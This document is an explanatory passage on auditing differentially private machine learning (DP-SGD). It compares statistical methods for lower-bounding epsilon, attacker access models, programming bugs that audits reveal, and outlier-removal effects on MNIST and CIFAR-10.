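Direct certification is much harder for correctly implemented DP-SGD because attacks on it are never close to perfect. For Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the attack that determines ε raises a false alarm about once in 100 million tries. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes et al., 2023) reports one test in which the direct method needed 100 million observations to reach the theoretical ε.

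They found a shortcut that needed only 1,000. If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, one pair of error rates determines the whole curve:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR),

again with the cautious limits in place of the measured rates. In the example with 200 models of each kind, this gives μ ≥ 1.34 − 0.71 = 0.63, which corresponds to ε ≥ 2.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (calculation). The direct method gave 0.97 from the same counts. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that converting μ to ε in this way preserves the confidence level.

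The extra strength comes from the assumption about the curve's shape, which random sampling can violate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) shows that hiding the intermediate models can violate it too. It also shows how much the choice of statistics affects the lower bound. The next table gives four lower bounds from the same MNIST models, trained with ε = 10 and a blank image as the canary.

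| Method | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian curve, threshold chosen on the same models | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Gaussian curve, half the models held out | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Direct, threshold chosen on the same models | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Direct, half the models held out | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Only the last row gives a formally valid bound. Most published audits use a method closer to the one in the first row. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the same observations used for the estimate is common but technically invalid. Small differences between published audits therefore mean little unless the auditors used the same statistics.

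### Attackers who see every update

Nasr and colleagues gave their auditor most of the powers that the accountant assumes an attacker has, including a view of every noisy update, but used ordinary training data instead of a worst-case dataset. In each round, the program computed one noisy gradient sum with a planted gradient and one without it. The planted gradient was zero in all but one coordinate, where it equalled the clipping norm, so it was nearly orthogonal to the real gradients.

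The auditor then measures the component of each noisy sum along the planted direction. After rescaling, these scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means 0 and 1, the same two distributions that the accountant compares for one step. Every step provides new observations, so two training runs are enough. The auditor uses a PLD accountant to convert the one-step result into an ε for the whole run.

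*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) further reduces the computation an audit needs by training the model only once. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the coin flips and may skip uncertain cases. If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the other flips were, so the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. For example, 80 correct guesses out of 100 give a lower bound of 0.96 with 95% confidence (own calculation).

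Both teams audited image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network.

| Computed ε | Two runs, direct method | Two runs, using the curve | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 2 | – | – | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | – |

Nasr and colleagues measured an ε of 7.09 for training with a computed ε of 8, using a Bayesian interval instead of Clopper–Pearson limits. An earlier audit in the same setting had found less than 1. The increase came from better statistics, not from the training becoming less private.

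The one-run audit used 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training images and reduced accuracy from 78% to 76%. To certify an ε of 3.5, the audit must get more than 97% of its guesses right. The best test on Gaussian noise with this (ε, δ) pair is right only about 80% of the time, but the audit can exceed that rate by skipping uncertain cases. Adding canaries helps only up to a point, and experiments in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) suggest that for some algorithms the one-run bound never reaches the true ε. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets closer by using the distribution of the scores, with lower bounds at 63% to 84% of the computed ε.

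The computed ε is therefore at most slightly too high for an attacker with full access. Better accounting cannot lower it much unless it assumes a weaker attacker or more favourable data.

### Programming errors that audits reveal

An audit that comes close to the computed ε can also detect small mistakes. Nasr and colleagues put three errors into a program that claimed ε = 1.27 for one step:

- **Clipping after averaging.** The program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Every method detected the violation, but only the audit based on the curve showed how severe it was, with a lower bound above 35.
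- **Repeated noise.** The random number generator could start from only 100 different seeds, so there were only 100 possible noise vectors. The direct method missed this. A similar error had occurred in an official example for JAX, Google's machine-learning framework, which reused a seed for different groups of parameters.
- **Too little noise.** The audit based on the curve detected the error once the true ε reached 1.57. The other methods still missed it at 2.17.

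These tests put the canary in every batch, so they check the clipping and the noise but not the sampling. They would probably miss a program that shuffles its data but reports the ε for Poisson sampling. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that testing only inputs and outputs works poorly for software that chains many private steps, and proposes a debugging tool that also looks inside the program.

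### Attackers who see only the final model

Most users of a model never see its intermediate versions and cannot insert gradients into its training. Nasr and colleagues tested an attacker with this limited access by training 1,000 models with a planted image and 1,000 without it. For CIFAR-10 at a computed ε of 8, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of about 1.6. The bound was smaller for less accurate models, and the audit detected no leakage for a dataset of random pixels and labels.

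Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured much more leakage by choosing initial parameters that made the canary easy to detect. This is a valid test because the privacy guarantee holds for any initial parameters. At a computed ε of 10, the measured ε was 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41 and 0.69 for ordinary initial parameters. Models trained on smaller datasets also leaked more, with the measured values rising to 7.21 and 6.95 for 1,000 training records.

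Clipping gradients and keeping the updates secret do not replace the noise. Nasr and colleagues also trained models with clipping but no noise, and audited only the final models. Even with a clipping norm of 0.1, the lower bound on epsilon was 23.4.

### What hiding the intermediate models can guarantee

If the developer publishes only the last model, adding up the privacy loss of every update can greatly overstate the total when the training loss is convex, which means it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. If the training loss is also smooth and the learning rate is small enough, applying the same gradient step to two models never moves them further apart. Later steps therefore cannot enlarge a difference caused by one record, and each step adds noise that helps hide it.

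Suppose training uses a record only once, and the final model contains the noise of that round and of 99 later ones. With k = 100 rounds of noise, the record's privacy loss is

ρ = 1/(2kσ²).

For σ = 4, this is 1/3,200, compared with 1/32 if the attacker sees the update itself (calculation). The general result, privacy amplification by iteration, dates from 2018.

In 2022 Altschuler and Talwar proved that for convex loss functions, the total epsilon can stop growing with the number of training rounds T if the parameters stay within a region of limited size. The parameters of two runs can then never be further apart than the width of that region, however long training lasts. The noise added in the last rounds can mask a difference of that size, including whatever earlier rounds contributed to it.

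*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) explains that the convex argument does not carry over to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. *It's Our Loss* (2024) rules out any guarantee for all non-convex losses by constructing a loss function that makes the final model store information about every intermediate model. An audit of that final model found as much leakage as the standard calculation allows, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection.

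The constructed loss is unlike anything a developer would choose. Hiding the intermediate models may improve privacy for the losses used in practice, but nobody has identified a property of those losses that gives a general guarantee, so developers who publish only the final network must still report the ε for all updates.

### Typical examples and outliers

The accountant also assumes that the protected record's gradient reaches the clipping norm in every round. Many examples have much shorter gradients, especially once the model predicts them well. If a record's gradient has length sC, with s below 1, the formula for the digit run becomes

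μ ≈ q√(T(e^(s²/σ²) − 1)).

For s = 0.1, μ falls from 0.254 to 0.025, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ falls from 0.95 to about 0.07 (calculation). An unusual image whose gradient is always clipped still has an ε of 0.95.

Feldman and Zrnic turned this idea into a training method in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2021). The method adds up each record's own privacy loss and stops using the record when the total reaches a limit. Unlike the ordinary ε, a record's individual ε depends on its gradients, so publishing it would reveal something about the record.

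Audits also find more leakage for unusual examples. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports a test with coloured digits in which three-quarters of each class had one colour and the rest another. A canary with the less common colour gave a lower bound of 1.145, compared with 0.043 for one with the common colour. Both values use the Gaussian shortcut, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers. An average over all training examples would hide the greater risk to minorities.

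### Lower measured leakage at the same computed epsilon

The August 2026 paper then tries to reduce measured leakage by removing outliers during training. After every epoch, the program permanently drops the five examples in each class with the largest gradients, measured by their largest coordinate. Over 100 epochs this removes 5,000 images, which is 8.3% of MNIST or 10% of CIFAR-10.

Removing data in this way could itself leak information, but the paper proves that the computed ε stays the same. Each example's score depends only on that example and the current noisy model. If two datasets differ in one record and the program drops the same number of top-scoring examples from each, the remaining datasets still differ in at most one record. The proof does not account for the order of the records, so it does not cover DP-FTRL.

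For each audit, the researchers trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without it, and the auditor saw only the final models. These results are for ε = 10 and use the Gaussian shortcut, with the threshold chosen on the same models.

| Dataset and canary | Ordinary DP-SGD | With outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST, mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, image along the direction of least variation | 3.46 | 0 |
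| CIFAR-10, mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, image along the direction of least variation | 2.93 | 0 |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 comparisons, but the average doesn't show the harm to minorities. When 5% of each class had the less common colour, the filter removed 21% to 28% of those images and less than 1% of the others. When only 0.5% had the less common colour, the filter removed all the images with it.

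The researchers also tried to defeat their own filter. The filter still removed an image designed to avoid removal, after about 17 of the 100 epochs on average. Planted gradients worked better. The researchers added 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly shorter ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, so nothing cancelled the second. The lower bound for the whole group of canaries rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This does not contradict ε = 10, because that guarantee protects one record at a time. The researchers could not reproduce the attack with planted images.

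### Pessimistic epsilon or weak attacks

One explanation for the gap is that the computed ε is calculated for worse conditions than those of ordinary use. Someone who can only query a finished model cannot see its updates, choose its initial parameters or insert a gradient, and most people's records are not extreme outliers. For CIFAR-10 at a computed ε of 10, an audit under these ordinary conditions measured an ε of only 0.69. The audits that measured higher values gave the auditor powers that few real attackers have.

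The other explanation is that the attacks are still weak, and the history of audits supports it. At a computed ε of 8, better statistics and stronger canaries raised the measured ε from below 1 to about 7 for attackers with full access. For attackers who see only the final model, a different choice of initial parameters raised it from 0.69 to 4.96 at the same computed ε. Defences without a proof have also failed against later attacks. For example, HAMP hides how confident a model is in its answers, but a later attack that used only the predicted labels detected 28.5% of planted examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

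The gap between measured leakage and computed epsilon probably arises partly because the calculation overestimates what a realistic attacker could learn, and partly because audits miss some leakage. Audits that give the attacker full access find leakage close to the computed value, so any large overestimate must come from assuming such an attacker and worst-case data. How much a weaker attacker could learn from a typical network remains unknown, because audits provide only lower bounds. A developer who trains at ε = 10 and measures 0.5 therefore cannot report 0.5 as the guarantee. Justifying a guarantee below 10 would require a proof for the losses and access conditions used in practice.
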